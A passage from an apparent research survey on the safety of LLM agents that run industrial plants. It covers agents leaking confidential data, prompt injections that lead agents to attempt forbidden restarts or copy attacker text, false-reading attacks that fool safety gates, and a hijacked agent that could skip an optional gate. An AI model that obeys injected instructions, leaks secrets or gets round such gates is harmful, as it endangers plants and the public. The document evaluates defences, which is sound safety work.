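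No later work has repeated the experiment, but some supports parts of its findings. Ma and colleagues confirm that an agent told to trust a colleague often overshares, though they did not vary the level of trust. In another test, they varied who made a false claim about the cause of an incident. Reviewing agents publicly repeated the claim in 1.7% of cases when it came from an intern and in 20.0% when it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer. How a colleague is described can therefore change what an agent does, at least when it judges a claim. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, assume the paradox holds and propose permissions that lapse when an agent becomes unreliable. They tested the idea in a numerical simulation, which is weak evidence of how language models behave.

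### Local or cloud models

A model that runs on site keeps prompts away from an outside provider unless the software silently falls back to a cloud service, as it did in the home experiment. Agents can still overshare with one another, and logs and passwords need the same protection as before.

The main objection to local models is that those small enough to run on a plant's own hardware may be weaker. This may not matter much for well-defined work, since a local model with 31 billion parameters ran the simulated Siemens factory. It is harder to judge how well local models protect confidential information, because Llama 3 8B had the highest over-exposure rate at high trust but the lowest at medium trust.

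A weak model may also seem discreet only because it shares little information. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters in conversations between two agents. Llama 3.1 8B shared 24.5% of the facts a task required and 0.8% of those it should have kept private. Qwen3 8B in its reasoning mode shared more of both, at 33.0% and 2.2%. No model combined high completeness with low leakage, and leakage was up to three times as high in six-turn conversations as in single-turn ones.

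Training can weaken this link. Gurung and colleagues trained their small Qwen model to answer questions without revealing private facts in its searches. Leakage fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, and accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. Training for accuracy alone increased leakage. Few plants could do this training themselves, but a vendor could do it for many customers.

Someone also has to maintain a local model by patching the server, replacing failed hardware and testing each new version of the model. Running the model locally keeps plant data more confidential, but it may make the system easier to manipulate through hidden instructions, because Claude Opus 5, which resisted them best in Gray Swan's test, is not available to run on a plant's own hardware.

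A compromise is to use both local and cloud models. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that answer simple requests locally and send complex ones to the cloud. This saves time and money but protects secrets poorly, because an agent needs drawings and a long history of readings to diagnose a difficult fault, and these would go to the cloud with the request. A plant that cares about secrecy should sort requests by the data they contain rather than by their complexity. General questions about a protocol can go to the cloud, while anything that involves drawings, safety limits or live readings stays on site.

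Another compromise puts a strong model in charge of weaker ones. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 600 office tasks without an attacker. The table shows results averaged over four arrangements with a supervising agent.

| Supervisor | Workers | Runs in which sensitive data reached the wrong audience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.5% |
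| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.4 Nano | 20.3% |

The mixed team did worse than the team of weak models. The strong supervisor often left out the user's restrictions when it delegated work, and the weak workers then took actions that strong workers would have avoided. Nano is a cloud model, so it only stands in for a small local one. Still, a plant that plans to pair a cloud supervisor with local workers should test the whole team, because testing each model alone would not reveal this problem.

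### How a leak prepares a false reading

Stolen data can help an attacker falsify sensor readings without raising an alarm. The attacker needs to know how the readings depend on one another, which the matrix H describes. Engineering drawings contain much of this information, and a long record of readings reveals some of it because the readings of related sensors change together. An agent's log may also show the alarm limits, and therefore how large a false change can be before someone notices. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that attackers can use centralised operational data to cause a more targeted physical effect.

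In PLCBench, attackers' agents succeeded more often when they had more information about the process. These agents had live readings, however, so stolen files might help less.

Leaked messages help an attacker write false instructions because they show who gives orders, how those people write and which requests the agents treat as routine. In the simulated nuclear control room, impersonating someone in authority was the most effective strategy even though the attacker had no real messages to copy. An attacker who obtained an agent's standing instructions would also learn which checks it makes and which sources it relies on. A maintenance schedule shows when staff expect unusual readings and may have switched off an alarm.

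Plant operators can change a stolen password in minutes, but moving sensors or redesigning a process can take years. A buyer of the configurations stolen from Micro-Comm, for example, could use them long after the breach. After such a leak, operators should assume that attackers know how the plant's sensors are related, and check whether each critical reading has an independent source that the attackers could not falsify at the same time.

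## Safeguards between an agent and the machine

Because hidden instructions and false readings can mislead even the best language models, engineers need safeguards outside the model, which keep working after an attacker has taken over the agent. Each one relies on something different:

| Safeguard | What the plant has to be able to trust |
|---|---|
| Limited permissions | The list of permitted calls and the software that enforces it |
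| Message authentication | The secrecy of the keys |
| One-way data flow | The network's layout |
| Deterministic gate | The gate's limits, its model of the process and its data |
| Human approval | A person's attention, time and information |
| Independent safety system | A separate sensor and switch |

Safeguards that rely on the same thing can fail together, so a plant with several may be less protected than it seems.

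### Limited permissions

The simplest way to prevent an action is to give the agent no tool for it. Permissions can also limit the values an agent may send. If the heated tank's agent can only set targets between 75 and 82 °C, a hijacker who asks for 94 °C gets an error.

In *Device Context Protocol*, Yang (2026) builds such limits into the commands for small devices. A file lists each device's functions, the unit and permitted range of every value, and the permission a caller needs. A program called the bridge checks each call against this file before it reaches the device. Stating the unit helps because a model told to raise the temperature to 72 may send that number to a device that uses degrees Celsius. Some functions also offer a dry run, in which the device reports what a command would do without carrying it out.

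Yang gave five models three tools to set a smart lamp's brightness, set a text label and restart the lamp. Adversarial prompts led the models to make 675 tool calls. The models had no permission to restart the lamp, and the bridge rejected all 138 calls in the test of that rule. Plain MCP let all 138 through because its tool descriptions don't include such permissions. A well-written description in OpenAPI, a standard for web services, did as well as the new protocol, so the protection came from the permission check itself.

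Prompt injections produced another 160 calls. In 7 of them the model tried to restart the lamp, and in the other 153 it copied the attacker's text into the label. The bridge rejected 78% of the calls, including all 7 restarts and the 118 labels that broke its rules on length or format. It accepted the other 35 labels. In a factory, another agent might later read such a label and follow it.

The checks added no measurable delay. A command and its reply took 15.60 milliseconds, compared with 15.59 for a simpler protocol without checks. But the permissions don't limit how often an agent may use a tool, so a hijacker could switch a permitted device on and off until it wears out.

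*IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) applies similar limits to industrial protocols. Its MCP servers for Modbus, MQTT and OPC UA let an engineer disable all writes. When a server refuses a call, it returns a structured error that helps the agent tell a prohibited action from a broken connection.

The researchers tested the servers in 870 runs with 2,820 tool calls. All 480 ordinary runs succeeded, and the servers returned a proper error in all 210 runs with a deliberate fault. One stress test failed every time because the MQTT server did not reconnect within a second of a broker restart, though it reconnected when given three seconds. All the equipment was simulated and no language model took part, so the tests show only that the servers follow their own rules.

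Those rules may not enforce the limits a process needs. In one test, a server refused to write 70,000 to a Modbus register, which can hold numbers only up to 65,535. But if the register stores a tank's temperature in tenths of a degree, so that 784 means 78.4 °C, a server with only this check would accept 1,200, or 120 °C, even if that were unsafe for the tank. IndustriConnect also has no permissions for individual users and no audit log. Xavier and colleagues recommend adding both, along with human approval for safety-critical writes.

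Permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do, but they do not stop it from choosing a harmful value within the permitted range. A false reading can lead an uncompromised agent to do the same. The main drawback of permissions is lost flexibility, since an unusual fault may call for a value or a tool that the permissions do not allow.

### Message authentication

In Zhan and colleagues' home-automation experiment, the broker accepted forged commands because the sender's name was only text. A message authentication code prevents this. The sender and receiver share a secret key, which the sender uses to calculate a short code from the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. An intruder without the key cannot forge or alter a message undetected. The receiver also has to check a timestamp or sequence number in the message, or it would accept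 a copy of an old command.

Authentication does not stop a hijacked agent, because the agent has a valid key. It also cannot correct a reading that someone falsified before the sensor's software added the authentication code.

In Yang's protocol, the code is optional and adds 16 bytes, which nearly doubles a typical 19-byte command. Managing the keys is usually more work than sending the extra bytes. If all agents share one key, any agent can still forge messages from the others, so each pair of agents needs its own key. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*, the NSA acknowledged in October 2026 that older OT equipment may also lack the security controls of office systems.

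### One-way data flow

A plant can send copies of its readings to an agent outside the OT network and accept no connections in return. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend this arrangement, which they call push-based, because it keeps the AI system from becoming a permanent route into the plant. Some plants enforce this one-way flow with a data diode, which can physically transmit in only one direction.

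A strict one-way link prevents a hijacked agent from sending commands to a PLC, whatever method the attacker used. The agent can still give people bad advice, and data still leaves the plant.

An agent behind a one-way link cannot request more information from the plant. Xia's agents used smart meter readings to expose false data, but behind such a link they could have checked those readings only if the plant had already sent them. A person also has to carry out every recommendation, which may take minutes or hours.

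### How a safety gate works

If an agent is to command equipment directly, a safety gate can check each action first. For the heated tank, the steps might be as follows:

1. The agent proposes a tool call that sets the target temperature to 84 °C.
2. The gate checks fixed limits, such as whether the agent may use this tool and whether 84 is in the permitted range.
3. The gate copies the tank's current state into a physical model and tries the action there. The model predicts that the temperature will briefly reach 87 °C.
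4. The gate compares this prediction with the limit, which is 90 °C.
5. The gate sends the same call to the PLC. If the prediction had been above 90 °C, it would have rejected the call and told the agent why, and the agent could have proposed something else.

A simpler gate skips steps 3 and 4. It is faster, and nobody has to maintain a model, but a fixed limit cannot account for the state of the process. Pumping four cubic metres into a tank is safe when the tank is nearly empty and dangerous when it is nearly full.

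The gate is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer for the same action and state. Its decision does not depend on the agent's explanation, so a persuasive message cannot change it. By contrast, hidden text can mislead or delay a second language model used as a guardrail.

A gate can also restrict agents to a fixed set of options. In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) let language models suggest defences for an IoT gateway under attack. Ordinary software then picks a combination from a catalogue of ten. None of the chosen defences conflicted, but the software guarantees this by rejecting conflicting combinations.

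A gate can prevent only the kinds of harm that its limits cover. For example, a gate that checks only level and temperature would let an agent add the wrong ingredient.

### SiLR: a gate for a grid that is already in trouble

In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a model-based gate on a small simulated power grid. They chose a situation where some power lines are already overloaded and the agent needs several actions to relieve them. An obvious design fails in this situation.

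A gate that accepts only actions that leave the grid completely safe would reject the first step every time, because some lines would still be overloaded after it. In three scenarios with seven runs each, the agent never made the grid safe again under such a gate. Without a gate, it succeeded in one of the 21 runs.

A gate can also accept any action that raises the total overload by no more than a small margin. If two lines each have an overload of 10 and an action changes these values to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1, but the overload on one line nearly doubles. Even the best version of this gate allowed only 9 recoveries in 21 runs, because it often accepted an early step that left the agent stuck.

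SiLR's gate checks each line separately and accepts an action only if no new line becomes overloaded and no existing overload worsens by more than about 5%. With this gate, the agent recovered in all 21 runs. In a larger test with 24 scenarios, it recovered in 120 of 120 runs, compared with 96 of 120 with the gate that checked the total. Each check took 17.5 to 30 milliseconds, much less time than a language model takes to respond.

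The researchers then attacked the agent in 60 runs. They gave it a false high-priority order, told it in every observation that all readings were normal, or instructed it to make changes too small to matter. None of the attacks succeeded, but the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0 to 6%, so the result does not rule out occasional success.

An attack counted as successful only if the grid ended up worse than it would have without any action, or if the agent reported a recovery that had not happened. An attack that only kept the agent from doing anything useful while lines stayed overloaded therefore did not count, although such a delay could damage a real line. A gate cannot prevent this delay, because it can only reject bad actions, not make the agent propose good ones. The gate's 5% allowance also compounds, so its rule would let an overloaded line become 48% worse over the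 eight steps in a run.

The attackers could falsify the agent's inputs but not the gate's. Zhou and colleagues gave the gate the true state of the grid, whereas a gate in a plant has to rely on sensors. The gate's predictions were also exact, because it made them with the same simulator that stood in for the grid.

### A false level reading and a float switch

Suppose a tank is 5 metres high and has a base of 2 square metres. The gate allows levels up to 4.5 metres. The true level is 3.5 metres, but an intruder has changed the reading to 2 metres. The agent proposes pumping in 4 cubic metres for the next batch, which would raise the level by 2 metres.

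| | Level before | Level after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to the false reading | 2.0 m | 4.0 m | The gate approves |
| In the real tank | 3.5 m | 5.5 m, if the walls were high enough | The tank overflows |
| In the real tank, with a float switch at 4.7 m | 3.5 m | 4.7 m | The switch stops the pump |

The gate calculated correctly and applied the right limit. The agent's agreement adds no protection because the agent used the same false reading.

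The float switch rises with the liquid and cuts the pump's power at 4.7 metres, after 2.4 cubic metres have gone in. It does not use the level reading and has no network connection, so the intruder's change does not affect it.

### Gates with their own evidence

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia measured this kind of failure on a simulated version of the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard model of a local power grid. The 1,654 requests to export more solar power were deliberately difficult because they would leave voltages near the limit of 5% above normal.

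The ordinary gate relied on the falsified data and approved 95% of unsafe requests. A stricter limit was a poor solution. With a safety margin of 0.5% of the normal voltage, the gate still approved 71% of them. A margin of 1% reduced this to 22%, but the gate then rejected every safe request in the test.

Xia's remedy is to give the gate evidence that the attacker cannot alter:

1. The gate predicts where the extra power would raise the voltage most.
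2. It reads four smart meters at those places.
3. It adds the predicted rise to each meter's reading and rejects the request if any result is above the limit.
4. If all four pass, it first allows a quarter or half of the request and checks that the voltage rises as predicted.

For example, the falsified data might show a house's voltage as 1.02 times normal when its meter reads 1.04. If the request would add 0.02, the ordinary gate calculates 1.04 and approves it. The new gate calculates 1.06, above the limit of 1.05, and rejects it.

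With this method, the gate approved only 3.1% of unsafe requests. It also rejected 22% of safe requests, while the ordinary gate rejected 3% when not under attack. The 22% rate would be much lower in normal operation, because every safe request in the test was within 1% of the limit. Reading the meters takes minutes, which is acceptable for changing an export limit but far too slow for a control loop.

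The gate has to give the independent readings priority over the suspect data. Xia also tried adding the same four readings to the general estimate of the grid's state, but the false data outweighed them. With both methods set to reject the same share of safe requests, the estimate let through 32% of unsafe requests and the new gate let through 8%.

An attacker who knew how the gate worked could also exploit the fact that it predicted the voltage rise partly from each installation's reported output. If an installation falsely reported that it was almost at full power, the gate assumed it could add little more and predicted only a small rise. The gate then approved 87% of unsafe requests. Xia changed the prediction to start from the operator's own export limits, after which the best adapted attack got 20% of unsafe requests through. The attacker chose from a fixed set of methods, so a more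 inventive one might do better.

Even without an attacker, the new gate approved 12% of unsafe requests when the smart meters had the same wrong phase labels as the grid's records. The ordinary gate approved 42% under the same conditions.

Xia also tested whether the gate has to be compulsory. When it was optional, Claude Haiku 5.5 used it in 93% of runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them, and making it compulsory did not reduce their violations. But a simple script that never chose to use the gate caused 72 violations when it was optional and none when it was compulsory. A hijacked agent could also skip an optional gate, so a plant should make the gate compulsory.

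### Human approval

A person can notice problems that a gate's rules don't cover, such as an order to fill a tank that is due for cleaning. In May 2026, six national agencies advised keeping human approval for high-impact actions by AI agents, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

Human approval works only if the operator has time to think. If an agent manages 50 targets and changes each once an hour, an operator who approves every change has to make a decision every 72 seconds. People who face constant requests may stop reading them, like the user in veganmosfet's demonstration who had clicked "always accept". Requiring approval only for a few important actions makes careful decisions more likely, but the rest then need another safeguard.

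The operator also needs better information than the agent had. In the tank example, an operator whose screen shows a level of 2 metres would probably approve the pump too. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors or their own senses. Here the operator could look into the tank. The approval screen should at least show a reading from a second source and the exact command, since a hijacked agent can write a misleading summary of it.

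There is little evidence on how well people would perform this job. The simulated nuclear control room, for example, used a program in place of a human approver. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need to judge its output or take over from it.

Human approval can delay an action by a few seconds, or by several hours if, for example, the only qualified engineer is asleep. The plant therefore needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. Approving them automatically would let an attacker succeed by waiting, while rejecting them could leave a real fault unattended.

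### Independent safety systems

The float switch and the switch that shuts off the heated tank's steam at 95 °C work the same way whether the problem comes from a hijacked agent, a false reading, a late command or a flaw in the gate.

But independent protections only prevent the harm they were designed for. A batch can spoil at 90 °C without triggering the steam switch, and neither switch stops an agent from revealing a recipe. Independent protection is also harder to design where no single action is always safe, as with chemical dosing.

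These systems add no delay to normal operation, but someone has to install and test them. A float can stick, and nobody may notice until the tank is full. The systems also have to be truly separate from the rest of the plant. If the float switch only sends a signal to the PLC that runs the pump, an intruder who controls the PLC can ignore that signal. For the same reason, an agent should have no tool that changes a safety limit or disables an automatic shutdown.

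### What the agencies recommend

The December 2025 guidance comes from CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies, which together represent the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend that plants push data out of OT without giving AI systems standing access. They also advise operators to involve people in critical decisions and to limit active control by AI when no human is in the loop. Any process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. The agencies also ask operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job.

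The agencies' firmest statement is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself and that it can invent plausible but false information. Since they use "safety" to mean functional safety, this rules out letting a language model decide whether to override the steam switch, but not letting it choose the order of tomorrow's batches.

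Many decisions fall between these two. Filling a tank is routine, but it becomes a safety decision if nothing except the agent prevents an overflow. Adding a float switch limits the damage from a mistake and also means the agent no longer makes the safety decision.

Newer guidance is stricter about agents but less specific to industrial equipment. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Their intended readers include critical infrastructure operators, but they discuss agents mainly in IT environments. Taken literally, their advice would rule out most agents that command machines.

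It can be hard to tell which tasks are low-risk. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that researchers still need to find ways to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are in fact low-risk, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He was discussing agents that defend computer networks, but the same difficulty arises in a plant, where moving a plate one step along a conveyor is harmless unless someone is reaching into the machine.

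In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for incidents in which an agent exceeds its instructions. The agencies give unauthorised use of physical actuators as an example. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the practices include minimal permissions and a means of stopping an agent quickly. They are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test agents. The agencies do not treat harm from a prompt injection as primarily a failure of control over the agent, because the agent was following an attacker's instructions.

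### Agents that act and agents that write programs

The best argument for letting agents act in a running plant is that they can handle faults nobody foresaw. In the Siemens simulation, they often worked around machines that falsely reported success. An agent would save little time if a person had to approve every step of a plate's new route. A one-way link would prevent the agent from moving the plate at all.

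The agent with the gate recovered in every SiLR run, which seems to support this argument. But SiLR selected scenarios that a conventional optimisation program could also solve, so its results don't show that the grid needed an agent. They do show that a gate can make an agent much more useful.

An agent can instead write a control program that engineers review before it runs, as Siemens' Eigen Engineering Agent does. They can test the program in simulation without time pressure. Once it is on the PLC, the program responds within a predictable time and does not depend on a model service. An attacker can still hide an instruction in a document the agent reads, but the resulting code must pass review. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly suggest putting an AI system's recommendations through a plant's existing process for approving changes.

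Engineers reviewing a long program may miss a subtle error, which the PLC will then repeat every time it runs the faulty code. The program also can't respond to a fault that neither the agent nor the engineers considered. If the conveyor sticks for the first time at night, the line may stand still until morning. The agent could then draft a check for that fault, and once the engineers approved it, the PLC could handle the next stuck conveyor by itself.

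The choice between an agent behind a gate and reviewed programs depends largely on how much harm an hour's stoppage would do compared with a wrong action. On a conveyor with reliable guards and emergency stops, a wrong move may damage only a few plates, so a gated agent could be worth the risk. In chlorine dosing, a wrong action could harm the public and no default is always safe, so reviewed programs are the better choice, even if operators sometimes have to handle an unexpected fault by hand.
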